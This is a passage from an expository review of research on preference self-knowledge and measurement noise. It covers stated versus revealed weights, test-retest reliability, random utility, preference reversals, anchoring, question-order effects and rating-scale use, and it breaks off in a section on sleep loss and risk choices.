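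Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the weights that participants had stated, and then estimated the simulated people's weights from their choices. Although these people had perfect self-knowledge by construction, the average correlations between their stated and estimated weights were only 0.69 to 0.79, because 14 choices are too few to estimate the weights precisely. The real participants' correlations should therefore be compared with this range rather than with 1. They were still clearly below it, but by only about half as much as they were below 1.

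### Why the figures differ

The correlation of 0.52 for schools is not directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes, because Morris and his co-authors correlated the weights of different attributes within one person, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights of a single attribute across people. Suppose everybody gives size a weight of about 0.6, the kitchen 0.3 and traffic 0.1, with small personal differences. A person who knew only this general pattern and reported it as her own would get a correlation close to 1 across her attributes. But if everyone did this, we could not tell from their reports who cares unusually much about size. The observer comparison deals with this problem for the studies of homes and films, since the observers also knew the general pattern.

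The tasks also differed, and Cash and Oppenheimer's had only fourteen choices. That is too few to estimate one person's weights separately, so their method relies partly on the group average, which pulls extreme weights toward the middle. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) develops the same method under the name Knowledge of Weights. Cash and Oppenheimer acknowledge there that it may be inaccurate for people who decide by a single attribute. The highest weight it gave anyone in that paper was about 70%, so someone who truthfully reported 100% would look wrong.

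The same paper gives a reason to think that longer tasks overstate how well people know their own preferences. Making more than 100 choices in a row may tire people and push them toward simple rules that they wouldn't normally use and that are easy to report. If the long task led half the participants to choose by a single attribute, it partly created the self-knowledge it measured. The other participants were also accurate, which limits how much this can explain, but they may have simplified too.

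Other features of the homes and films studies probably made people's reports more accurate. The researchers told participants at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it, and questioned them straight after the last choice. They also excluded between 16% and 22% of recruits, some for giving incoherent answers about whether they wanted more or less of an attribute, and those people may have had poor self-knowledge. The homes were presented as tables of nine scores, which is not how most people see a home when they are looking for a real one. The results therefore show what people can report when they are watching themselves under good conditions, and they may overstate how much a person knows about a choice she made last month without much thought.

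Cash and Oppenheimer found that the weights people stated predicted their later choices almost as well as weights estimated from their earlier choices. They had 239 people choose among homes and state their weights, then return one or two days later to choose among different homes. The weights estimated from 14 of each person's first-day choices correctly predicted 84% of the later choices, and the stated weights predicted 82%.

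Knowing one's weights is only modestly useful for finding things one enjoys. A person can know how much danceability counts in her choices without knowing how much she will like a particular song. In another study, 220 people chose among three pop songs from descriptions of features such as tempo and danceability, then listened to all three. Leaving out ties, only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. People who knew their weights better were not reliably more likely to pick their favourite. When they picked wrongly, they tended to lose somewhat less enjoyment, but the correlation was only 0.22.

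### Printed attributes and hidden influences

People in these studies reported their weights fairly well, while people in the older experiments missed what had influenced them. Both results can be right, because they concern different parts of a choice. A fuller model of the value of an option would be

$$V = \text{weighted attributes} + b \times \text{position}$$

where *b* is the pull of being in a certain place on the table or screen. Morris and his co-authors asked only about the attributes. They also shuffled the order of the options, so any effect of position would tend to cancel out of the estimated weights. A participant could have had a strong preference for whatever appeared on the right, been completely unaware of it, and still earned a perfect score. With identical stockings, only something like position could favour one pair, so Nisbett and Wilson were asking about the part of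 the choice that a shopper had least reason to notice.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain the accurate reports, since attributes printed in a table are both noticeable and plausible causes of a choice. It is harder for the theory to explain why observers were less accurate than the choosers, because it predicts that the two groups would do equally well. At least for choices of this kind, people seem to know more about their own priorities than the theory predicts.

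## Asking the same person twice

Poor self-knowledge explains only part of the gap between people's reported priorities and their actual choices. Some of the gap is random error, since people would have answered or chosen slightly differently on another day. Researchers estimate how much by asking the same people the same question again.

### Test-retest reliability

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same people taken at different times. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, treat each answer as a true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true value, and vary equally on both occasions, the correlation estimates

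$$r = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Suppose each answer carries a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the worked example at the start. If people's true ratings also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the reliability is 0.5. In a more varied group, where the true ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the same error gives a reliability of 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.8. Low reliability can therefore mean that people have similar true ratings, even if each of them answers with some care. A shift that everybody shares also doesn't affect the correlation. If everyone's second rating were exactly one point lower than their first, the correlation would be 1.

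Krueger and Schkade asked 229 working women in Texas how satisfied they were with their lives, on two Thursdays two weeks apart. The answers correlated 0.59, compared with 0.96 for household income. Most of the inconsistency is probably noise rather than real change in the women's lives, because in an older study they cite, people answered a life satisfaction question twice within an hour and the correlations were still only 0.40 to 0.66.

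Asking several questions helps, though less than one might hope. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, where the average gap was about 27 days, the reliability was around 0.67 for single questions and 0.80 for a scale that averages five statements about one's life. If five questions with a reliability of 0.67 had independent errors, their average should reach

$$\frac{5 \times 0.67}{1 + 4 \times 0.67} \approx 0.91$$

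The comparison is rough because the five statements differ from the single questions. But people answer all five in one sitting, so anything peculiar to that day can push all five answers the same way, and averaging them won't remove that effect.

### How noise weakens correlations

Noise in either of two measures makes them look less related than they are. This is called attenuation. With independent errors,

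$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.42, or about 0.52. Someone who took the 0.52 at face value would conclude that people know themselves much less well than they do. Cash and Oppenheimer's simulated people, who knew their own weights perfectly, fell short of a correlation of 1 for the same reason.

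Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by √(*r*₁*r*₂). This is important for risk preference (how far a person favours or avoids options with uncertain outcomes) because different measures of it barely agree. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of it in a single day. Some asked people to describe themselves ("Are you generally a risk-taking person?"), others asked how often they did risky things such as smoking, and the rest were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Most of these tasks were for real money. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

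Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 such measures from 579,114 people. Both teams found that the tasks were the least reliable:

| Kind of measure | Frey and colleagues, after six months | Bagaïni and colleagues, with lasting change modelled separately |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.68 | 0.61 |
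| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Reliability varies widely around these averages. For reports of frequency, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated it at 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for ethical risks. It also varies between tasks. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence* covers 220 studies of a task in which people pump up a simulated balloon, and gives a retest reliability of 0.54. It calls this satisfactory, though *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as a benchmark.

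Economists have often distrusted self-descriptions because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and have preferred tasks with money at stake. The figures above fit poorly with that view. One reason may be that a person who describes herself as cautious is drawing on many remembered episodes, which averages out some of the noise, whereas a task records her choices on one occasion.

Self-descriptions and lottery choices seem to measure largely different things, so neither is much use for checking the other. In Frey and colleagues' data, self-descriptions and tasks correlated 0.06 on average, and noise doesn't explain why the correlation is so low. Correcting for noise by dividing by √(0.68 × 0.46) raises it only to about 0.11. The researchers also corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap between the two kinds of measure remained, although they warn that the correction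 exaggerates correlations when reliability is low.

### Random utility

Reliability describes a group of people. To say how noisy one person's choices are, we need a model of a single choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the same thing makes a somewhat different impression on a person each time they consider it. On any one occasion, the utility of option A is

$$U_A = V_A + \varepsilon_A$$

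where *V* is its usual value to that person and *ε* is a random error. The person chooses A whenever *U*<sub>A</sub> happens to exceed *U*<sub>B</sub>, so they sometimes choose the option they usually value less. Models of this type are called random utility models.

Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution. Economists, following Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, more often use a slightly skewed distribution, because it leads to the logit model, the simple formula that Morris and colleagues used for choices between homes. The table below applies it with their β set to 1. If *P* is the chance of choosing A, two independent choices disagree with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*):

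| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance that two choices disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

The values of *V* here are measured relative to the size of the errors. Doubling both would leave all the percentages unchanged. A researcher who sees only choices therefore can't tell a person with weak preferences from one with strong preferences who chooses carelessly.

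Psychologists and economists also disagree about where the randomness is. Thurstone thought it was in the person. Economists often use the error term to represent whatever the researcher failed to observe, such as a commuter's hatred of a particular bus driver. The commuter may be well aware of this and avoid that bus every day. Repeating the question helps to distinguish the two, since a stable fact that only the researcher is missing would produce the same choice both times.

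### How often people change their choices

People sometimes change their choice when offered the same two gambles again. According to *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky first reported this in 1969. He showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and a large fraction gave different answers to the same question. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) had people answer 100 such questions on two separate occasions and used the answers to compare theories of choice under risk. A theory that assigns each gamble a fixed utility can't by itself explain why someone's choice changes, so it has to include an account of the errors.

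People can be very consistent about familiar matters. In *Confidence in Personal Preferences* (Koriat, 2012), 41 students answered the same 60 questions five times, over two days a week apart. One question was whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. On average, students repeated their first answer 97% of the time, though all but one changed their answer to at least one question. Some of the consistency may come from memory, since a question about dogs and cats is easy to recognise.

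Moral choices are less consistent when considerations conflict. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

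People departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Two answers from the same person differ more often than that, because either one can be the departure. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, two independent answers from her will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The departure rate may also be higher among everyone recruited, because two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more careful than average.

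Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their choices more often when they valued the two patients more similarly, and they take this as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. But a random utility model predicts the same pattern from noise alone, because an error of a given size is more likely to reverse a close decision. The same model explains why people who ranked life values in Liang and colleagues' survey moved the middle ones more than the top ones.

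A reversal need not be an error. A person who is indifferent between two gambles loses nothing by switching, and might switch on purpose to try both. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences* therefore repeated some questions several times in a row, so that the repetition was obvious, and asked people why they had changed their answers.

### Where the noise comes from

Koriat proposes that people's answers can vary even though their reasons stay fixed. Someone asked whether she would rather shop at a supermarket or a market might recall her last trip, notice that it is hot outside, and remember an item the market doesn't stock. She samples only a few of the many such considerations in her memory and gives the answer that most of them favor. If she is asked again, different considerations may come to mind, and her answer may change.

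Suppose 70% of her considerations favour the supermarket and she samples seven at random. At least four of the seven will favour it about 87% of the time. Two separate samples will lead to different answers about 22% of the time, although nothing in her memory has changed. On this account, she constructs each answer on the spot from a stable stock of considerations, so the average of many answers shows which option most of them favour.

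In Koriat's model, the samples are independent. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) argue in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* that they aren't, because a train of thought persists. Seeing French fries may make someone realise that they want something salty, and saltiness then also affects their next few choices.

Researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. For 26 of the 30, a model fitted to their other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did. When the researchers simulated people who chose by their stated prices plus noise, the stated prices predicted choices better than the model did. So the real people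 were not simply choosing by their stated prices with some noise added.

The researchers then let the values change after each choice. Their algorithm raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. An adjustment of $0.18 fitted best on average. With that adjustment, two snacks that both began at $1.50 would be valued at $1.68 and $1.32 after one choice between them.

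Chen and Risen's objection to Brehm's experiment applies to that figure. If the stated prices were noisy, adjusting them toward the choices would improve predictions even if nobody's tastes had changed. However, some pairs came up twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. If values were fixed and errors were independent, the time between them would make no difference. Memory of recent choices may explain part of this result, but otherwise Zylberberg and colleagues seem to be right that something in the valuation drifts within a single session.

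### Whether confidence predicts consistency

If an answer depends on a sample of considerations, a person may be able to sense how one-sided the sample was. Koriat had his students rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They repeated some of their first answers at least twice in the next four rounds, and others once or never. Among the 17 students with answers of both kinds, confidence averaged 82 for the more repeated first answers and 51 for the others. The students gave these ratings before any repetition, so growing familiarity with the questions can't explain the difference. The more repeated answers were also faster, taking 4.4 seconds on average, against 7.6 seconds for the others.

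Students were also less confident when they departed from their usual preference. When they gave one answer four times and the other once, their confidence averaged 69 for the usual answer and 41 for the exception. All 26 students in the comparison were less confident in the exception. A person can therefore get some idea of whether her answer would be the same next week from how sure she is and how long she hesitated.

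Confidence does not show that an answer is correct. Koriat also asked the students to guess which option most of the others preferred, a question with a right answer. Correct guesses were the more confident ones on the 49 questions that most students got right, but wrong guesses were the more confident ones on the ten that most got wrong. If most of what comes to mind is misleading, a person will be confidently and consistently mistaken. There is no similar test for the students' own preferences, but nothing about how they arrive at confidence suggests it would work differently there.

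### Telling noise from real change

Suppose someone rates her job 7 in March and 5 in April. She may have changed her mind, or her opinion may have been 6 throughout, with an error of one point each time. We can't tell which from the two ratings alone. Krueger and Schkade point out that two reports aren't enough to test the reliability formula's assumptions about error.

Asking more often, at different intervals, helps because noise and change follow different patterns over time. Independent noise makes answers disagree equally after an hour or a year, while gradual change makes them disagree more as the interval grows. Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a model that uses this difference. In simplified form, the expected correlation after *t* years is

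$$r(t) = R \left[ (1 - c) + c\, s^{t} \right]$$

Here *R* is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, *c* is the fraction of that share that can change, and *s* is how strongly the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. With *R* = 0.6, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, the correlation is 0.60 for an immediate retest, 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten. A study with only the ten-year retest would find 0.33, and it would find the same correlation if nobody had changed and the measure were much noisier.

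When the two questions are close together, people who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are. A bad mood that lasts all day also shifts both answers alike if the questions are minutes apart, so its effect is counted as part of the person's true value. The same effect counts as noise if the questions are a year apart.

In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that some people's weights shifted a great deal. However, they measured the shift by adding up squared differences from one session to the next. That total can only rise, and noisy choices alone would make it rise quickly. Their prediction tests give better evidence. For the 153 people whose answers and weights were both unstable, a model trained on one session became worse at predicting later choices as time passed, in three of four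 tests. Steady noise would have kept the error rate level, so either these people's priorities were drifting or their choices were becoming noisier.

Another 147 people were stable on both counts but relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues wanted to know which answers an AI system for allocating kidneys should follow. If people were tired, the system should follow the early answers, and if they had made up their minds, the later ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that one has to ask people for their reasons, despite the problems with self-reports.

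An outside event can also help to rule out noise as the reason answers change. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the risk aversion and patience of 2,266 people daily during 2020. Both moved with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospitalisations. Independent errors would largely cancel out across so many people, and should not track hospitalisations. Alarming news may have made people want less risk, or it may have changed their answers without changing what they wanted.

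### Stable answers that are wrong

High reliability is no protection against a bias that persists. Suppose people's true appetite for risk varies with a variance of 1. Some also like to think of themselves as bolder than they are and others as more cautious, and this adds a lasting personal bias that also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to their true appetite. Random error adds 0.5. The retest reliability is then

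$$\frac{1 + 1}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.8$$

This meets the usual benchmark, but true preferences account for only 40% (1 / 2.5) of the differences between people's answers. Correcting for attenuation wouldn't help, because the formula treats the bias as part of the true value.

The same doubt applies to one of the most stable measures of risk preference. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from what their measures had in common, and people's scores on it correlated 0.85 over six months. The factor drew mainly on self-descriptions and reported habits, and hardly at all on the tasks, so it could in principle reflect a stable but mistaken self-image. They answer with evidence about impulsivity, a related trait. Descriptions of a person's impulsivity by others who know them correlate about 0.5 with the person's own description, but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. Friends may have absorbed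 the person's own account, but self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predict drug use and financial security better than the tasks do, which would be surprising if the self-reports were mostly a mistaken self-image.

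## Changing the question and its surroundings

Self-descriptions and gambling tasks may give conflicting results about someone's willingness to take risks because they measure different things. But experimenters can also get people to give conflicting answers about the same options by changing how they ask, which number they mention first, or which question they ask beforehand.

### Preference reversals

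Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. In one of their experiments people played for points that they could exchange for money, and one pair was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 386 points |
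| Long shot | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 385 points |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so it is reasonable to prefer either. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's notes on one student, he chose the safer bet all three times he saw the pair. He also stated his lowest selling price for each bet three times, giving 400 points for the safer bet every time, but 500, then 650, then 550 for the long shot.

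No single ranking fits these answers. If 550 points is his true price for the long shot, he values the bet and the 550 points equally, and the same goes for the safer bet and 400 points. His prices therefore imply

$$u(\text{long shot}) = u(550) > u(400) = u(\text{safer bet})$$

while his choices imply that *u*(safer bet) is greater than *u*(long shot).

His best strategy was to state what each bet was worth to him, so he had no reason to exaggerate his prices. After he named a price, a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played the bet. Suppose a bet was worth 400 points to him. If he asked for 500 and the wheel offered 450, he would miss a good sale. If he asked for 300 and the wheel offered 350, he would have to sell for less than the bet was worth to him.

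Reversals in this direction were common in all three experiments, and reversals in the opposite direction were much rarer:

| Experiment | Of choices of the safer bet, share with a higher price for the long shot | Of choices of the long shot, share with a higher price for the safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| 173 people, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 people, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
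| 14 people, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Random error can't explain this pattern by itself. Suppose a share *p* of people really prefer the safer bet, and everyone chooses the wrong bet with probability *r*. Then

$$\text{share choosing the safer bet} = p(1-r) + (1-p)r$$

If *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.2, the share is 0.38. Errors pull the share toward one half, but they can't push it past one half unless people are wrong more often than right. The same holds for prices. Yet in every experiment most choices favoured the safer bet (51% to 57%) and most prices favoured the long shot (61% to 88%). Random choice could also produce a split close to 51%, but people rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average on a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong", and no lower when they went on to reverse them.

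Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downward for the bet's other features, but not far enough. This hardly affects the price of a bet that almost always pays out, but it makes the price of a long shot much too high. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets would pay on average, while prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents less. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Across the 49 pairs in the second experiment, people's choices depended strongly on how much they could lose, but this did not affect the prices of the two bets differently. The ratio of the two possible winnings affected prices but not choices.

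If this is right, the prices are probably a worse guide than choices to which bet people prefer, because people calculate them badly. But comparing two bets side by side also makes some features more noticeable than others, so choices don't necessarily reveal a ranking that people already had.

At the end of the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 participants who had reversed and urged them to reconsider. They described a money pump to those who resisted. Someone could get the student above to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he likes better, and sell that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the same trades could then be repeated. Six participants changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers were how they felt.

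In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect came from weak incentives or some other flaw in the psychologists' methods. But reversals persisted, and were more frequent, when people played for real money. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to the changes that Grether and Plott made. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the effect among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so it isn't confined to students new to gambling.

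### Anchors and prices

If people base a price on whatever number is at hand, a number unrelated to the product might affect it too. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy it.

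Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. For the other products, the highest fifth offered two to three times as much as the lowest. A number that influences a later judgment this way is called an anchor. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seem to have known which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

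Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student's range is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. If her number is 25, she could answer the first question either way. If she agrees to buy the ordinary wine for $25, she will then price it at $25 or more and the better wine higher still. Her answers are consistent with each other, although she might have priced both wines far lower if her number had been 8.

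People asked to value a product may be trying to guess its shop price, so the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise that participants had already heard. They asked some participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for various lengths of time. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. Because the 50-cent group held out for more, it sold fewer listening sessions and earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for the 10-cent group.

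In a similar experiment with social security numbers as anchors, 90 students also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. The anchor changed the price they asked for but not the rank they gave the noise. This is some evidence that the anchor didn't change how much they disliked the noise, and that they had trouble only with pricing it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, questions whether people can reliably tell if a familiar experience is pleasant at all, a stronger claim that the rankings don't support.

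Later attempts to repeat the anchoring results have had mixed success. A 2012 study by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect on the prices people would pay for any of six products. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), Yoon, Fong and Dimoka found strong effects in three new experiments and could not explain the earlier failures by differences in procedure.

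One possible explanation is that people don't always realise an anchor is meaningless. In one older experiment, 34% of participants said they had considered their social security number informative. To make the randomness obvious, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. The fifth with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each extra euro in the anchor, people asked for about 2 cents more, and the data make an effect much above 14 cents unlikely.

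Ioannidis and his co-authors also pooled earlier experiments with real payments. They found sizeable effects when people could have thought the anchor was informative and none when it was plainly random, but the results for plainly random anchors came from only two papers, their own and Fudenberg's. A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from research on many kinds of judgment. It finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is random or people have an incentive to answer well.

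So the social security results probably overstate how easily a meaningless number can change what people will pay. If people take the anchor as a clue to what a product normally costs, it changes their belief about its price, and someone with stable preferences may sensibly offer more for a keyboard after learning that keyboards are expensive. Most prices people see in ordinary life do look informative, so a shop or survey that suggests a figure can still influence what people say they would pay.

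### Question order

Earlier questions can also change an answer even when they don't mention a number. In a 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the answers was −0.12 when the life question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. They concluded that the dating question had made students think about dating when they judged their lives.

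*What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean* (Robinson and Klein, 2018) describes three ways people might answer a question about life satisfaction. They might review each part of their lives and combine the results, construct an answer from whatever comes to mind, or recall a judgment they made earlier. Someone who rarely drinks coffee may have to think about whether she likes it, but a regular drinker can answer "a lot" at once. Question order should have the most effect on people who construct their answers on the spot.

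If everyone did that, order effects would be large and life satisfaction would be unstable. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that order effects were usually small, so Strack's result was unusually strong. Robinson and Klein similarly argue that people know a great deal about their lives and will draw on that knowledge whatever the previous question was.

The economist Angus Deaton nevertheless found a large order effect in Gallup's daily surveys of Americans. People who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower on a ladder from 0 to 10. He calculated that three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average that much. Most of the effect disappeared when Gallup inserted a question about people's personal lives between the political questions and the ladder question.

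Both findings can be right, because many order experiments ask first about something like marriage, which most people would consider anyway when judging their lives. Few would think of Congress, so a question about politics can add a new consideration, and for many Americans an unwelcome one. The resulting shift is a bias, so interviewing more people in the same order would not have reduced it. Asking about life first avoids the problem, and randomising the order at least shows how large it is. Mood may affect the answer too, but rearranging the questions can't control it.

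### How people use a rating scale

Two people who feel the same can give different ratings if one avoids the ends of the scale. Robinson and Klein report that average life satisfaction, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, is about 75, and that cultures differ by as much as 14 points. Some of that gap reflects real differences in living conditions, but some may arise because people in certain cultures describe themselves more modestly.

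Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure such habits with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everybody. A simple version of the idea assumes that

$$\text{report} = a + b \times \text{true rating}$$

where *a* moves all of a person's answers up or down and *b* stretches or squeezes them. Suppose Ann and Ben rate the darkness of two grey discs whose true ratings are 20 and 80. Ann answers 35 and 65, so her *b* is 30/60 = 0.5 and her *a* is 25. Ben answers 10 and 90, so his *b* is about 1.33 and his *a* about −16.7. If both then rate their lives at 60, the corrected ratings are

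$$\text{Ann: } \frac{60 - 25}{0.5} = 70 \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{60 + 16.7}{1.33} \approx 57.5$$

Benjamin and his colleagues tried calibration questions on about 3,350 people online. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale, and these differences were related to demographics. Correcting for them changed some of the conclusions researchers would normally draw from such data.

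The correction works only if people use the scale in the same way for grey discs and for their lives. A modest person may hesitate to rate their life highly but not to call a disc very dark. The correction also magnifies noise for people like Ann, since dividing by 0.5 doubles any random error in her answer.

Not every difference between ratings comes from scale use. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) gives the example of someone who rates her life satisfaction at 9 although she reports as much unpleasant feeling as pleasant. Another person reports mostly pleasant feelings but rates his satisfaction at only 6. Both may be answering accurately, using different standards for a good life. Adjusting their satisfaction ratings to match their feelings would remove the information the question was meant to collect.

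Scale use matters mainly for comparisons between people. If Ann rates tea above coffee, she will still rate tea higher when she uses a narrower range of the scale. For the same reason, scale use can't explain preference reversals. A person who inflates every price by half will still put the higher price on the bet they value more.

### Whether experience uncovers preferences or creates them

Paul Slovic argued from preference reversals and similar effects that people often construct their preferences while answering, using methods that depend on the task. Plott, who had failed to eliminate the reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but must discover them. On his account, people act on impulse when a task is new and come closer to their underlying preferences with practice, feedback and a reason to take care.

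Greater consistency with practice doesn't show whether people are discovering a stable preference or constructing one, because someone who has constructed a price may remember it and stick to it. If people are discovering a preference, the starting point should matter less and less, and prices should come to agree with choices, whereas people who are constructing one may settle on different answers depending on where they began.

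Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, studied preference reversals in markets and, according to Collins and James, made them less frequent. Plott would expect this. But Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in the auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price. If the market price for a long shot is lower than what a person would have asked, following it will remove some reversals even if the person has learned nothing about their own tastes.

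Ariely and his co-authors ran a test that can separate the two. Fifty-three students bid in small groups to be paid for listening to the unpleasant noise. Some groups had first considered doing it for 10 cents and others for a dollar. In each of nine rounds, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Bids became more alike within seven of the eight groups, but the groups with different anchors did not move toward each other. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups.

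An observer who saw only one of these groups might have concluded that its members were discovering how much avoiding the noise was worth to them. The comparison between groups supports Slovic, though nine rounds with a strange product are a limited test. Participants had also already heard the noise, so they had little left to discover about it. They lacked a way to convert their dislike into cents, and they could not learn from hearing the noise again whether 60 cents was too little.

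In the wine experiment by Ioannidis and colleagues, people's prices also moved toward those of the people around them. After two rounds of trading, the average gap between a person's price and their group's earlier average had fallen from €2.06 to €1.64. People in groups of eight gave less weight to their own earlier price than people in pairs did. They may have been conforming, or they may have treated other people's bids as evidence of the wine's shop price. The die rolls used as anchors had no effect to begin with, so the experiment couldn't show whether trading removes an anchor's influence.

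The interviews about the money pump are just as hard to interpret. Nine of the 11 participants gave up at least one of their answers when they saw the conflict, as people might when they discover a mistake. But the interviewer had become more and more insistent, and some may have made up a new answer to satisfy her.

Plott's view fits familiar comparisons better than prices. Koriat's students rarely changed their answers on comparisons such as dogs versus cats, and nearly all of Ariely's students ranked the two wines in the same order whatever their anchor. There is much less evidence that people have a stored answer to find when they put a money value on an annoying noise or choose between two bets of almost equal worth. Testing directly whether people discover their preferences requires knowing what those preferences are, so Jason Delaney and colleagues assigned tastes to their participants.

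## Sleep loss: changed preferences, changed strategy or no change

Experimenters can also keep the question the same and change the state of the person who answers it. Sleep is convenient for this because researchers can randomly assign people to go without it and use wrist monitors to check that they complied. Most of these experiments concern risk preference. Some researchers report that people who are short of sleep gamble more, while others find that they gamble less or about as much as usual. These results are hard to reconcile partly because the number of gambles a person takes can change for several reasons.

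### What a change in choices can mean

Suppose a woman makes 100 choices between a sure payment and a gamble. She takes 30 of the gambles when rested and 36 when short of sleep. Her preference may have shifted, so that she now values gambles more highly. But her choices may simply have become noisier. If she chooses as usual 70% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, we should expect her to take

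$$0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 50 = 36$$

gambles, even though she likes risk no more than before. She may also be using the information differently, for instance by looking at the chance of winning and ignoring the size of the prize. If most of the gambles have good odds, she will then take more of them. In any of these cases she may fail to notice that her choices have changed.

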